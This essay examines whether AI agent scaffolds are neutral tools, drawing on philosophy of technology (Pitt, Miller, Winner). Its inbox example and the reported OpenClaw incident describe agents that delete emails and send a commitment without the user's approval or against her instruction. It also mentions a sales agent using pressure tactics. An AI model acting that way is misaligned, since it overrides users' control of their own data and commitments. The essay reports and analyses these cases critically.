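# Are Agent Scaffolds Neutral Tools, or Do They Embed Dispositions?

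## What an agent scaffold is and what it would mean for one to be neutral

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent. It gives the model instructions, tools and memory, limits what the model may do, and runs the loop in which the model acts. Without a scaffold, a model takes in text, produces text and stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for developers, adds that a model alone keeps no memory between calls and can request a tool but cannot run one. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are well-known scaffolds for writing software.

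Philosophers of technology have long disagreed about whether tools are morally neutral. *Technology and Neutrality* (Heyndels, 2023) traces the dispute between those who think artifacts contain no values, such as the philosopher Joseph Pitt, and those who think some designs plainly do. The usual examples are hammers, bridges, sea dikes and park benches. A scaffold is also an artifact, since people make it on purpose and give it a function. It differs usefully from a hammer because an engineer can put the same model into two scaffolds and compare what happens.

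### The parts of a scaffold

An agent scaffold is built around a loop. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the one in Claude Code. The scaffold sends the model the user's prompt, standing instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with text, a request to use one or more tools, or both. The scaffold runs the tools, adds the results to the conversation and calls the model again. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for some failing tests to be fixed. The model first requests the test command, and three tests fail. It then reads the two relevant files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, which pass. Its last message requests no tool, so the loop ends. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a similar loop in ReAct, a very simple scaffold, where the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats.

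The standing instructions make up the system prompt. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) assembles the prompt for its own scaffold from six components: an identity for the agent, stored memory, guidance on each tool, facts about the computer it runs on, rules of behaviour, and skills for particular domains. People usually write these in configuration files, so an operator can edit them without changing the program.

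A tool definition gives the model a function's name, description and inputs. The list of definitions determines what the model can request. OpenDev, an open-source coding agent described in Bui's *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), relies on this for safety. In its planning mode, the model receives only tools that read, so it has no tool for changing a file. Small changes in a tool's description can also change what the model accomplishes, as Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) point out in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*.

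Memory covers the text the model is given during a run and what the scaffold stores for later runs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long run fills it. Claude Code then compacts the conversation by replacing older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the scaffold resends with every request.

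Permission settings decide which tool calls run at once, which wait for a person's approval and which never run. When Claude Code blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries something else or reports that it cannot proceed. Permission settings take effect outside the model, whereas a line in the system prompt that tells the model to ask before deleting works only if the model follows it. Sandboxing, which Gertler and colleagues also separate from permissions, sets a technical boundary around the files, networks and programs the agent can reach, but an agent can still destroy work inside an intact sandbox.

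The stopping rule is the last part. Normally the loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool request, but an operator can also cap the number of turns or the money spent. In the test-fixing example, a cap of two turns would have ended the run before the model edited anything.

Developers do not agree on a name for all this. Bui calls the work of assembling the agent before the first prompt "scaffolding", and the software that runs it afterwards the "harness". Hugging Face's glossary makes a similar distinction but lists managing the model's context under scaffolding, while Bui lists it under the harness. METR uses "scaffold" for the whole layer, while Anthropic uses "harness". Gertler and colleagues use a single word because a running agent keeps reassembling its prompt and tool list, so assembling the agent and running it overlap. "Scaffold" here covers both, for that reason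 and because the question of neutrality applies equally to a line in a prompt and to the code that acts on it.

The boundary between scaffold and model is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Gertler and colleagues note that developers train some models with particular scaffolds. An agent's habits may then come partly from a scaffold it no longer uses. Some agents can also change their own scaffolds. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models propose edits to the scaffolds they were running in, and kept the edits that passed tests.

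### One model, two inboxes

Suppose a small firm, the operator, gives its staff an email assistant. It gets a scaffold from one company and a model from another, connects the staff's mailboxes, and adds a line to the system prompt saying to keep inboxes short. An employee then asks the assistant to tidy her inbox.

The maker of the first scaffold has supplied three tools, for searching mail, reading it and writing drafts. The scaffold sends the model the employee's request, the firm's line and the three tool definitions. The model requests a search for everything older than a month. That cut-off comes from the model's training, not from anyone in the firm, so if anyone chose it, the model developer did. The scaffold runs the search and returns 300 messages. The model reads them and classes 280 as newsletters and expired notices. In another, a supplier asks about a delivery date, and the model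 requests a draft reply that accepts the date. The scaffold saves the draft. The model has no tool for removing emails, so it finishes with a list of 280 to delete and a note about the draft, and the inbox stays as full as it was. The loop stops there because the scaffold maker wrote it to stop at a message without a tool request. The employee goes through the list and keeps a receipt that she needs for a refund. She also sees that the delivery date is wrong and corrects the draft.

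The firm then switches to a second scaffold and changes nothing else. Its maker has added tools for deleting and sending that run without approval by default, and the firm keeps that default. Searching, reading and sorting go as before. This time the model issues requests to delete the 280 messages and send the reply to the supplier, and the scaffold carries out both. The closing message correctly reports a tidy inbox, but the receipt is gone and the supplier has a written promise that the employee has never seen.

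The model made the same two mistakes with both scaffolds. The employee caught them with the first scaffold because nothing could happen to her mail until she acted, but with the second she could find them only after they had affected her mail.

Real products have moved between these two designs. An older version of Anthropic's documentation describes the connector that links Claude to Gmail as read-only, unable to create, send or modify email. The list of tools in Anthropic's *Gmail* now includes drafting, replying, forwarding and sending. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported the addition and recommended that users keep the approval step, which is on by default. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, the agent asks before it sends anything, except in a setting called Auto mode, where an automated check looks for risky actions but can miss some. In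 organisations on Anthropic's business plans, account owners decide whether members may drop the approval step. So the scaffold maker sets the default, the operator decides how far users may depart from it, and users may have some choice within that limit.

The mail service also affects what an agent can do. Google grants other companies' software access to Gmail in fixed bundles of permissions called scopes, and no scope allows drafting without also allowing sending. A draft-only agent therefore has Google's permission to send, and it is limited to drafts because the scaffold maker withheld the sending tool. Permanent deletion requires the broadest scope. If the second scaffold's maker had requested a narrower one, the 280 emails would have gone to the trash, and the employee could have recovered her receipt.

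Something close to the second run happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who lost more than 200 emails to an autonomous assistant called OpenClaw. She had told it to suggest deletions and "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a test inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a malfunction in which the agent ignored her commands. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, instead mentions "compaction effects" and reports that her full inbox was too large for the prompts that had served as a guardrail in the trial. If compaction removed the instruction, the model did not ignore it but no longer had it. On either account, Yue's safeguard was an instruction. A permission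 setting that held every deletion for approval would not have depended on whether that instruction was still in the model's context.

### Value, affordance, disposition and default

A value is something people can endorse and try to live by. Heyndels gives autonomy, fairness and loyalty as examples, and distinguishes the value from the act of endorsing it.

An affordance is an action that an object makes possible or easy for a given user in given circumstances. The delete tool affords deletion to a model that can fill in its inputs correctly, but only once someone has connected a mailbox.

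A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the example of a glass that is disposed to shatter when struck. A glass can have that disposition without ever breaking.

A default is the setting that applies when the user doesn't choose one. In the second inbox run, sending without approval was the default, and the firm accepted it by not changing the setting.

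### Three questions about neutrality

Someone who calls a scaffold neutral may be denying that it embodies values, that it affects what the agent does, or that its maker bears any responsibility. These are separate claims, but writers on technology often run them together. The philosopher John Danaher, in a post for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, rejects the first two together as the idea that a technology "has no biasing effect, or cannot embody a certain set of values". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* also warns that talk of technologies as moral agents tends to blur the claims that they are value-laden, that they shape human action, and that they are agents in their own right.

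**Can an artifact bear a value?** Suppose the maker of the read-and-draft scaffold built it to keep users in charge of their own mail. Someone who thinks artifacts can bear values might say that this aim is part of the design, even when nobody is using the software. The value-neutrality thesis, in Heyndels's strict form, denies that any artifact can have a value in this way. One sound counterexample would refute the thesis, so its critics can accept that many tools are neutral.

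**Does a scaffold change what an agent tends to do?** Experiments can help answer this. Zhang and colleagues write *M* for a fixed model, *h* for the scaffold and *x* for a task. Running *M* under *h* on *x* produces an output and a trace, which is the record of messages and tool calls. To test the inbox scaffolds, an experimenter would keep *M* and *x* the same, swap *h* and compare the traces over many runs, since a single run can't establish a tendency. A scaffold would be neutral in this sense if the swap made no difference. This standard is almost impossible to meet strictly, because a model without a delete tool can't delete anything. A more demanding comparison looks only at actions that both scaffolds allow, such as whether a model with a delete tool reads fewer messages before deciding what is clutter.

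Neutrality can concern which people or firms are responsible for the result of using a scaffold. After Yue lost her emails, Ahmed asked whether responsibility lay with the user, the developer or a lack of regulation. For a scaffold to be neutral in this sense, its maker would have to bear no responsibility for what others did with it.

The inbox runs show why answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The delete-and-send scaffold made the employee more likely to lose mail she wanted. But an icy road makes accidents more likely, and nobody thinks ice has values, so a critic of neutrality needs a further argument to show that the effect reflects a value in the software. The effect also doesn't settle who is responsible for the missing receipt. The scaffold maker turned approval off, but the firm could have turned it on, and the model made the sorting error.

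A scaffold can just as well embody a value without affecting the outcome. Suppose the read-and-draft scaffold does embody the value of user control, and each scaffold is paired with a more cautious model that always lists its proposals and waits for a yes. The employee then gets the same list from both scaffolds, so the first scaffold's value makes no difference to what happens to her mail.

Responsibility does not depend on whether software has values either. A person who thinks it has none can still blame the maker of the second scaffold, because people released its delete tool with approval turned off, perhaps carelessly. Heyndels, who believes that artifacts can bear values, also holds that humans are the proper targets of blame, and objects to makers using an artifact's values to escape blame.

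## The case that scaffolds are neutral tools

Joseph Pitt published the most thorough defence of the value-neutrality thesis in 2014. He denies that technological artifacts "have, have embedded in them, or contain values". On his view, only the people who build and use artifacts have values. The philosopher Boaz Miller rejects the thesis in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* but concedes that critics had not answered Pitt satisfactorily. That may be one reason engineers and the public still find the neutral view obvious. Costa and Andrade also argue against Pitt in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts* (2024), but call his defence the best available.

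### Pitt's argument

Pitt defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" that motivates a person or group to act. As a pragmatist, he takes endorsing a goal to mean acting to bring it about. He accepts that he must argue for the claim that values are not the sort of thing an artifact can have, because he would "win by default" if he simply asserted it.

His main example is the low bridges that the planner Robert Moses allegedly built to keep buses, and so poor and Black New Yorkers, away from Long Island's beaches. Even if Moses had that aim, Pitt argues, it can't be found in the bridges themselves. He imagines showing a critic the blueprint of one overpass and saying, "Please point to the place where we see the value." The arrow that marks the clearance shows only a distance, and the drawing has many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed. Nothing in the drawing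 shows that one number reflects prejudice and another engineering. Pitt asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" They can't be seen in the finished bridge either, which consists of stone and pavement.

A critic could reply that values are a special kind of property, real but irreducible to anything physical, as the philosopher G. E. Moore thought goodness was. Pitt thinks this reply weakens the critic's position. The critic still can't say where in the bridge the property is, so talk of it is only a figure of speech. The value would also now belong to the bridge instead of Moses, which is a much odder claim than the critic's original one.

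The blueprint challenge applies easily to software. Suppose someone says that the read-and-draft scaffold from the inbox example embodies user control. Pitt would ask which line of code contains that value. The code defines functions for searching, reading and drafting, but none for deleting. It would be identical whether its maker left deletion out to keep users in charge of their mail, because a lawyer was worried, or because the delete function wasn't ready by the release date.

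Pitt then asks whose value an artifact would hold if it held one. The president of his university, Virginia Tech, may see the football stadium as a source of prestige. The players may see it as a step towards a professional career, and somebody else may think a university has no business building one. The F-16 fighter is a weapon, but people also admire its speed and manoeuvrability. Many people also make decisions while an artifact is designed and built, each for their own reasons. Pitt sees no non-arbitrary way to choose one of these values as the artifact's own.

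His charge of triviality builds on the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists cannot decide how much evidence is enough without considering the consequences of being wrong. Miller illustrates this with engineers who could cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or a much cheaper new one. How sure they need to be that the new method is safe depends on how much they value safety relative to money, and the ceiling they build reflects that judgment. Pitt accepts all this, but argues that if this is what people mean by calling technology value-laden, they are only saying that human decisions involve values, which is not specific to technology.

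Costa and Andrade quote Pitt distinguishing two claims. The strong claim is that artifacts contain no values. The weaker claim, which he says he has mainly been defending, is that even if artifacts did contain values, there would be so many that saying so would tell us nothing significant. A counterexample to the strong claim would therefore leave much of his argument intact.

Finally, Pitt argues that a person who blames the gun is trying to avoid blame for firing it. "Machines don't make you do anything," he writes. Costa and Andrade point out that this argument attacks the critics' motives but doesn't show that artifacts are neutral.

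### Miller's replies

Miller reconstructs the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. An artifact contains values in a non-trivial sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artifact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artifacts.
3. So artifacts either contain no values or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Miller rejects both premises. He argues that Pitt's demand that values be identifiable confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. He traces the confusion partly to Pitt's definition of a value as something that motivates people, since people presumably have to recognise a value for it to motivate them. Miller thinks this definition is wrong because he can value the beauty of mathematics without any urge to do mathematics. He prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states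 of affairs above others, which leaves open whether an object could have one.

Miller gives the example of a blind woman who collects archery memorabilia. She values excellence in archery but may be unable to recognise it in an archer. He also points to the bars that divide city benches into seats. They stop homeless people from lying down, though most passers-by never notice that this is their purpose. Miller thinks such designs work so well because people overlook them.

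Miller's complaint about the definition is a good one. Costa and Andrade take it further: if values are motivating states of mind, and only people have those, then Pitt's view is true by definition. Miller's examples are weaker. As Heyndels replies, a value can be identifiable even if it isn't visible and not everyone can identify it. The archery enthusiast might recognise a good archer from her composure or from how long she takes over a shot. A programmer could tell from X's code whether it boosts the owner's posts, even though someone who can't program could not. To refute the premise, Miller would need an example of a value in an artifact that nobody could identify. He doesn't offer one, and he says that designers and historians can find the values that others miss. So Pitt can keep this premise, and his argument then depends on whether anyone can identify values in artifacts.

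Miller thinks people can identify the values in an artifact, and suggests several ways. Some designers write their values down. The design documents for a computer-game environment made to teach girls to program named autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Where there are no documents, people can ask what reason there could be for a feature. The reason for the bars on a bench, for example, is easy to work out. Unintended effects are evidence too. Early colour film rendered dark skin badly, and the standard card for calibrating prints showed a white woman, which suggests that the makers had white customers in mind. A neutralist might object that this is inference, not observation. Miller answers that scientific observation also needs theory. Without it, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron would be only a report of water drops behaving strangely near charged plates.

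After that, Pitt can hardly keep asking for a value with a colour or a weight. He can still answer that the evidence is about people, because a design document records what the designers wanted. Miller himself says that the document is a way to find out about an artifact's values and is not where they are located, so Pitt can accept all of Miller's findings and treat them as facts about the designers. Heyndels makes a similar point about Miller's example of a danger sign. Miller says that a sign embodies safety only if it has the right physical features, such as legible lettering that reflects headlights. A neutralist can agree that the message needs those features and still deny that the metal itself embodies safety.

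Pitt's blueprint challenge is easier to meet for scaffolds, because part of a scaffold's design document is also a working part. A system prompt may contain the sentence "Ask the user before deleting anything", which the model receives on every call, whereas drivers never read a bridge's blueprint. Pitt could no longer complain that critics have nothing to point to, though he would presumably reply that somebody wrote the sentence and that the preference in it is the writer's.

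To explain whose values an artifact holds, Miller compares values to money. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill because people share a belief about it, and it remains one if a few of them disagree. Similarly, a cross in a church carries a religious value whatever one visitor thinks. Miller admits that the stadium is a less clear case, but he notes that a university with no interest in football would have built something much smaller. Costa and Andrade argue more generally that people join a project for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with what the product is. A chair, for example, is for sitting on, even if the carpenter made it only for the wages and a guest later uses it as a weapon.

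Heyndels also thinks Pitt leaves out function. Pitt looks at a bridge and sees stone and pavement, but we can't tell from a list of materials and dimensions that a hammer is a bad one. We also need to know what hammers are for, and engineers describe artifacts in these terms all the time. This seems to me the most damaging reply to Pitt, but it doesn't fully refute him.

Hosting football matches is a function, not in itself a moral value, so a critic who has identified the function still has to show how a value follows from it.

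Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing to how long artifacts last. Attitudes to race in America have changed enormously since Moses's day, but his bridges, if the story is true, still keep buses out. A decision built into an artifact can keep having effects after people have rejected the reasons for it, which makes it more than just another human decision. Miller's other example is the New York subway, where planners could once have provided for disabled passengers but would now have to dig up much of the system to do so.

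This gives the critic's claim some content, because it predicts that effects will persist when opinions change. Pitt could answer that only the effect has lasted, and that an effect need not reflect a value, as with the icy road. If so, lasting effects would only make it more important to get a design right.

The point about durability is also weaker for scaffolds, since an operator can rewrite a system prompt in a minute. But Miller does give examples from software. In 2016 the computers controlling the US nuclear arsenal still dated from the 1970s and used eight-inch floppy disks. Old programs fill up with small fixes whose purpose nobody remembers, and organisations become afraid to replace them. Scaffolds may age in a similar way. Anthropic's *best practices* guide for Claude Code recommends that teams share a file of standing instructions and prune it regularly, because the model starts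 to ignore rules when the file gets too long. The guide recommends asking whether removing each line would cause mistakes, but someone who joined the team after a line was written may not know.

Miller replies that excuses work in both directions, since makers can avoid blame by saying their tools are neutral as easily as users can by saying they aren't. He also disputes the claim that machines never make people do anything, since a wall around a housing complex makes the neighbours walk around it. Costa and Andrade add that no court would accept "the machine gun made me do it", and that critics of guns aren't asking courts to accept it. The critics say that guns make some killings easier, which is compatible with blaming the killer.

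Neutrality also doesn't give engineers permission to build whatever they like. A neutralist can still object to a delete tool that runs without approval because people will predictably lose mail. Miller thinks this is a weaker reason, because the engineer has to weigh the expected harm against the expected benefits, whereas a tool with an evil purpose built into it should not exist at all. His argument is persuasive for death camps, his own example, but weighing harms against benefits seems to be what the maker of an email assistant should do.

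### Why a scaffold might be more like a knife than a dike

Pitt's critics are most convincing about artifacts with a single function. Miller reports a comparison by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes between sea dikes and knives. A dike's function is to protect people from flooding, which is hardly different from keeping them safe, while a knife's function is to cut, whether or not the cutting does any good. The best case for neutrality is that scaffolds are like knives in this respect.

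A scaffold's function is to run the loop in which a model acts, whether the agent is repairing software or planning a fraud. The user supplies the goal, and makers often want their scaffolds to be general-purpose. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, says its scaffold Deep Agents began largely as an attempt to find out what made Claude Code general-purpose and to take that further. In the sample code for Deep Agents, the developer names a model on one line and writes the system prompt on the next, and can change either.

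The ability to swap models also supports the neutralist case. LangChain advertises Deep Agents as working with any provider's chat models, so long as they can call tools. If one scaffold behaves cautiously with one model and recklessly with another, the difference seems to come from the models. The code is also open source under the MIT licence, so an operator who dislikes a prompt or a permission setting can replace it. An operator who considers a setting and keeps it has endorsed it, in Pitt's sense, which makes the preference the operator's. This argument is weaker if operators rarely look at the settings, because they can't endorse settings they haven't noticed.

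The makers' descriptions of their products only partly support the neutralist. Programmers call a framework "opinionated" when its makers have settled many design choices in advance, and "unopinionated" when they leave those choices to the developer. In its documentation, LangChain comes close to calling LangGraph, the software underneath Deep Agents, neutral. It describes LangGraph as "low-level" and says it "does not prescribe prompts or agent architecture". The *LangGraph overview* promises developers agents that "behave exactly the way your application requires".

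LangChain calls Deep Agents "more opinionated". It comes with planning, file access and default settings. The company's *Build agents for complex, multi-step tasks* defines scaffolds in general, which it calls "harnesses", as "opinionated agent frameworks". Anthropic used to call Claude Code unopinionated, but its current guide doesn't use the word.

The clearest claims of neutrality are therefore about a kit for building scaffolds, and they don't extend to the scaffolds people build with it. A developer who uses LangGraph to make the email assistant that can delete and send messages has to decide which tools it gets and whether using them requires approval, and the finished scaffold includes those decisions.

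A neutralist can accept that scaffolds are "opinionated", because an opinion about engineering is not a moral value. Costa and Andrade make a similar distinction between designing a chair to be comfortable and designing something for a moral purpose. A scaffold that has the model write a plan first, because planning improves results on long tasks, reflects no moral position. Permission settings are harder to classify. Asking before every deletion slows the user down, which is an ordinary engineering concern, but it also determines whether the user or the agent makes the final decision about her mail.

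### Practitioners who hold users responsible

Some people who build and sell agents hold something like Pitt's view. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents for businesses. Each 30-minute interview covered three invented scenarios, about a sales agent, an agent that assigns work to field staff and a purchasing agent that favours low-emission suppliers. The scenarios grew more difficult over a total of ten stages, and the interviewer asked for reasons at each stage. The researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped similar reasons.

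Roberts and Zarrin had expected people to argue from values such as fairness and privacy, which an earlier survey had used, but most rarely did. They grouped people's reasons as customer-centric, design-centric and ethics-centric. The customer-centric reasoners stressed legality and the customer's freedom to decide, and often treated AI tools as neutral instruments. One software engineer said that responsibility lies with the people using a tool and asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" A product manager said more mildly that customers are often closer to the decision.

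Others disagreed. Another product manager, whose answers the researchers coded as ethics-centric in eight of the ten stages, said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." A second software engineer wanted the agent only to make suggestions and supply data, and a human to make the final decision.

Eleven interviews can't show how common any of these views is. Roberts and Zarrin acknowledge that the sorting took judgment, and they recommend that more than one person check it in future studies. They list one engineering manager in their table as an example of design-centric reasoning but describe the same manager in their discussion as consistently customer-focused. The script may also have tilted the answers. Participants had to assume that the humans setting up the system fully understood how it would work, which makes it much easier to hold the customer responsible. The study does show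 that some practitioners reason this way and how they express it.

The engineer's comparison also leaves out that OneNote can store a plan for a robbery but can't carry it out or come up with a different one.

### When the user did not choose the act

Pitt's defence of the slogan about guns relies on this premise: "You choose to use this machine to commit that act." Choosing to use a gun is nearly the same as choosing the act, but a person can choose to use an agent without choosing everything it does. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code that they describe what they want and Claude works out how to build it. In the inbox example, the employee chose to have her mail tidied, but she did not choose to promise a supplier a delivery date.

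Roberts and Zarrin's sales scenario has the same structure. A company tells an agent to make as many sales as possible. The agent exaggerates, presses people to decide quickly and keeps following up, though nobody at the company asked it to. These tactics are all legal, but complaints soar.

A neutralist could say that users who want to choose each act can. By default, Claude Code asks before it writes a file or runs a command, and a person who approves the command has chosen it. But Anthropic warns in its guide that after the tenth approval, users are no longer really reviewing and are "just clicking through".

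A better reply is that the model chose the act and the scaffold only carried it out. The model decided that the receipt was clutter and the delivery date was fine. With a more careful model, the same scaffold would have done no damage. LangChain similarly describes Deep Agents' security as a "trust the LLM" approach, in which the agent can do anything its tools allow.

This explains the sorting error correctly, but it is awkward for Pitt because a model is an artifact too. If the model really chose, an artifact had something that moved it to act, which is close to what Pitt calls a value. Otherwise, the neutralist has to find a person who chose. Pitt took the second course in 2023 when he discussed facial recognition programs that had trouble identifying Black people. He traced the bias to the programmers and the data they used. Costa and Andrade object that a program can treat people unfairly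 even if none of its programmers was biased. Their objection is stronger in the inbox case, because nobody who trained the model considered this supplier or this date.

The neutralist can accept that and say that some outcomes aren't chosen by anyone. On this view, the promise to the supplier was an accident, and accidents can happen without anything having values. This answer is compatible with Pitt's thesis about artifacts but not with his slogan, according to which a person chose every such act.

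Blaming the model also fails to account for what a scaffold does by itself. LangChain's own security advice is to enforce boundaries through the tools and the sandbox rather than expect the model to police itself. In Claude Code, a user can add a script that stops the agent from finishing until a check passes, such as all the tests succeeding. If the script blocks the agent eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides it and ends the turn, according to Anthropic. The user wanted the agent to continue, and the model did not set the limit. Someone at Anthropic chose eight, and Pitt would say that any value behind that choice belongs to that person and not to the code.

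## The case that artifacts carry politics

The political theorist Langdon Winner made the low bridges in Pitt's blueprint challenge famous. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he used them to argue that people can build power over others into ordinary structures. He defines politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, together with what people do within those arrangements. Pitt was looking for values in the blueprint, and a bridge could change who can reach a beach even if, as he holds, it contains none.

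Winner argues that artifacts can be political in two ways. First, the design or arrangement of a device can settle an issue in a community. Second, some technologies are inherently political, meaning that they seem to require a particular kind of political relationship, or at least to suit it unusually well.

### Designs that settle an issue

Robert Moses built roads, parks and bridges around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Winner writes that some of the 200 or so overpasses on his Long Island parkways had as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, while buses were twelve feet tall. The parkway to Jones Beach, a public park that Moses prized, was therefore open to car owners but not to people who relied on buses.

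Winner also describes Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago. In the mid-1880s, McCormick spent about $500,000 on pneumatic moulding machines for the foundry. Unskilled workers could run them, but the castings were worse than before and cost more, and he abandoned the machines after three years. By then he had broken the skilled moulders' union, which was his reason for buying the machines. The politics in this case came from the purchase. A factory without a union might have bought the same machines in the hope of cheaper castings, so Pitt could attribute the politics to McCormick's motive rather than to the machines.

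The mechanical tomato harvester did harm that, in Winner's view, nobody plotted. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s onwards. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could make it pay. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even though the harvest grew, and some 32,000 jobs had gone by the late 1970s. Winner writes that "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance", because researchers and large growers had been serving each other's interests for years.

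The harvester benefited the kind of farm whose needs had guided the research. This pattern is what Winner means by politics, and he can point to it without claiming that the machine endorses anything. Pitt's defenders could compare the harvester to the icy road, which does harm without having values, but ice favours nobody in particular.

### The dispute over the bridges

The story about Moses comes from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges returns to the book and finds that Caro relied on two conversations. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, told Caro about the order to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, remembered noticing a low bridge, buying a yardstick and measuring the next one at eleven feet. He concluded on the spot that Moses had wanted to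 keep buses out.

Koppelman reasoned as Miller recommends to Pitt's critics, inferring from the bridges' low height the only reason he could think of for it. Joerges gives other reasons for the low bridges. American parkways had grown out of carriage drives through parks, and the authorities barred buses and lorries from nearly all of them. Moses could hardly have admitted buses even if he had wanted to, and higher bridges would have cost much more. People also didn't need the parkways to reach the coast, since Long Island already had a railway and a dense network of ordinary roads.

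Joerges therefore calls the story counterfactual, but he doesn't excuse Moses, whom he describes as a "structural racist" and who vetoed a rail branch to Jones Beach. The beach also stayed white. Joerges has the stronger argument about intention, because one engineer's recollection is weak evidence for such a famous claim. The ban on buses weakens the story less than it seems to, because Miller's point about durability still applies. A legislature could have lifted the ban quickly, but somebody would then have had to rebuild 200 bridges.

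Woolgar and Cooper replied in the same issue with *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (1999), which included a bus timetable. They joked that they had discussed publishing the timetable alone as the shortest definitive refutation ever, but they did not treat the matter as closed. They compared the bridge story to an urban legend, which people keep retelling and nobody can finally debunk, and concluded that technology "does and does not have politics". The timetable is not a definitive refutation, because it cannot show how tall buses were when Moses built the parkways. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, makes this point in SIGCIS's *Bridges & Empty Black Boxes*, an email discussion from 2015. He suspects that Caro was right at first and that buses later became lower.

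In his reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), Joerges denied that his case had ever depended on what really happened. He argued that teachers of social science should handle such parables with care, and that Winner's claims are doubtful for all artifacts, including those whose histories are better supported.

Without the bridge example, Winner would have no clear case of a designer shaping a structure to control other people. McCormick can't replace Moses, because he bought his machines and did not design them. The harvester example is unaffected, since it never depended on anyone's intention. Winner also doesn't mention Moses in his argument about inherently political technologies. James Sumner, another participant in the SIGCIS discussion, notes that the bridges take up only three paragraphs of the essay and thinks its argument about nuclear power is stronger.

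Scaffolds could settle issues in each of these ways. If the maker of the read-and-draft assistant left out the delete tool so that an employee would keep the final say over her mail, the case would resemble the bridge story, but the motive might be easier to confirm from the maker's own records. A firm could also act like McCormick by buying an agent that does worse work than its staff in order to weaken their union. Other firms would run the same scaffold for ordinary reasons.

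The harvester is probably the best guide to how this would happen. Suppose a maker judges each new version of its scaffold by how many tasks the agent finishes. A run that stops for approval when nobody is at the keyboard counts as unfinished, so the engineers remove one approval step after another. Each version leaves employees with fewer decisions to make, though none of the engineers wants that.

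### Technologies that need a certain kind of power

Winner begins his discussion of inherently political technologies with Friedrich Engels, who argued in 1872 that a cotton mill needs authority no matter who owns it. The spinning and weaving depend on each other, so everybody has to start and stop at fixed hours. Engels thought that workers who wanted to abolish authority in large-scale industry would have to abolish the industry itself.

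Winner's stronger claim is that some technologies *require* certain social conditions in order to work. His clearest example is the atomic bomb. As long as the bomb exists, he argues, a strict chain of command has to control it, because anything looser would make its use unpredictable. A weaker claim is that a technology is *strongly compatible* with some social arrangement but could work under others. Supporters of solar power said that it suited a decentralised, democratic society because households and towns could run it themselves, though a dictatorship could also put up solar panels.

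Winner also distinguishes conditions internal to a technical system from those external to it. Engels was writing about discipline inside the mill, while supporters of solar power had the wider society in mind. Nuclear power could involve both. A plant that handles plutonium needs guards and strict procedures inside. If plutonium went missing, the government might also feel compelled to search homes and watch people who had nothing to do with the plant.

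People who run large systems often say that hierarchy is a practical necessity. Winner thinks they are sometimes right, but warns that this argument tends to crowd out all other moral and political considerations. So it is worth checking what an agent loop needs before accepting that it needs anyone in particular in charge.

An agent loop does not require a single person in command. It needs a task, access to the accounts it will use, and a rule for what to do when the model requests a tool, and it runs the same way whether one person or a committee wrote the rule. A firm could have two people approve every deletion, or let a staff meeting write the system prompt. Engels similarly conceded that a majority vote might fix the mill's hours, so long as everybody then kept to them.

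It does suit one, though. A manager who wanted to send a misleading letter to every customer once needed staff to write and post it, and any of them might have objected. With an agent that can draft and send the letter, the manager needs only a model that complies. This changes the internal conditions of the work. The external claim, that a society full of agents would concentrate power in fewer hands, may also be true, but we can't establish it from the design of the loop because too much depends on who gets agents and what the law allows.

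The loop itself doesn't require cloud access, though some models do. If a developer keeps its model on its own servers, every scaffold that uses the model must reach it over a network. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, an operator with good enough hardware can run both model and scaffold in its own building, though most people don't. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) notes that anyone can set up the connecting software independently, but that providers host most agents and decide which outside services those agents may call. Cloud access is thus strongly compatible with the loop, and it has an external side, because one host's decision affects all of its customers.

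Dependence on a particular vendor is even further from being a strict requirement, since scaffolds such as Deep Agents work with many companies' models. But if a company trained its model with its own scaffold, an operator has a practical reason to use both. The company could make this pairing a requirement by refusing to let other companies' scaffolds use its model. That requirement would come from its terms of service, and the company could drop it without changing the scaffold's code.

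### Whether to build it, and with which features

Winner points out that people choose whether to have a technology and then choose its features. After agreeing to a new power line, for example, people in a region still have to argue about its route and the design of the towers. Both choices can shift power from one group to another. People have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, because equipment, investment and habit soon fix their early choices. For this reason, Winner compares innovations to laws and the founding of states, and thinks they deserve the same care.

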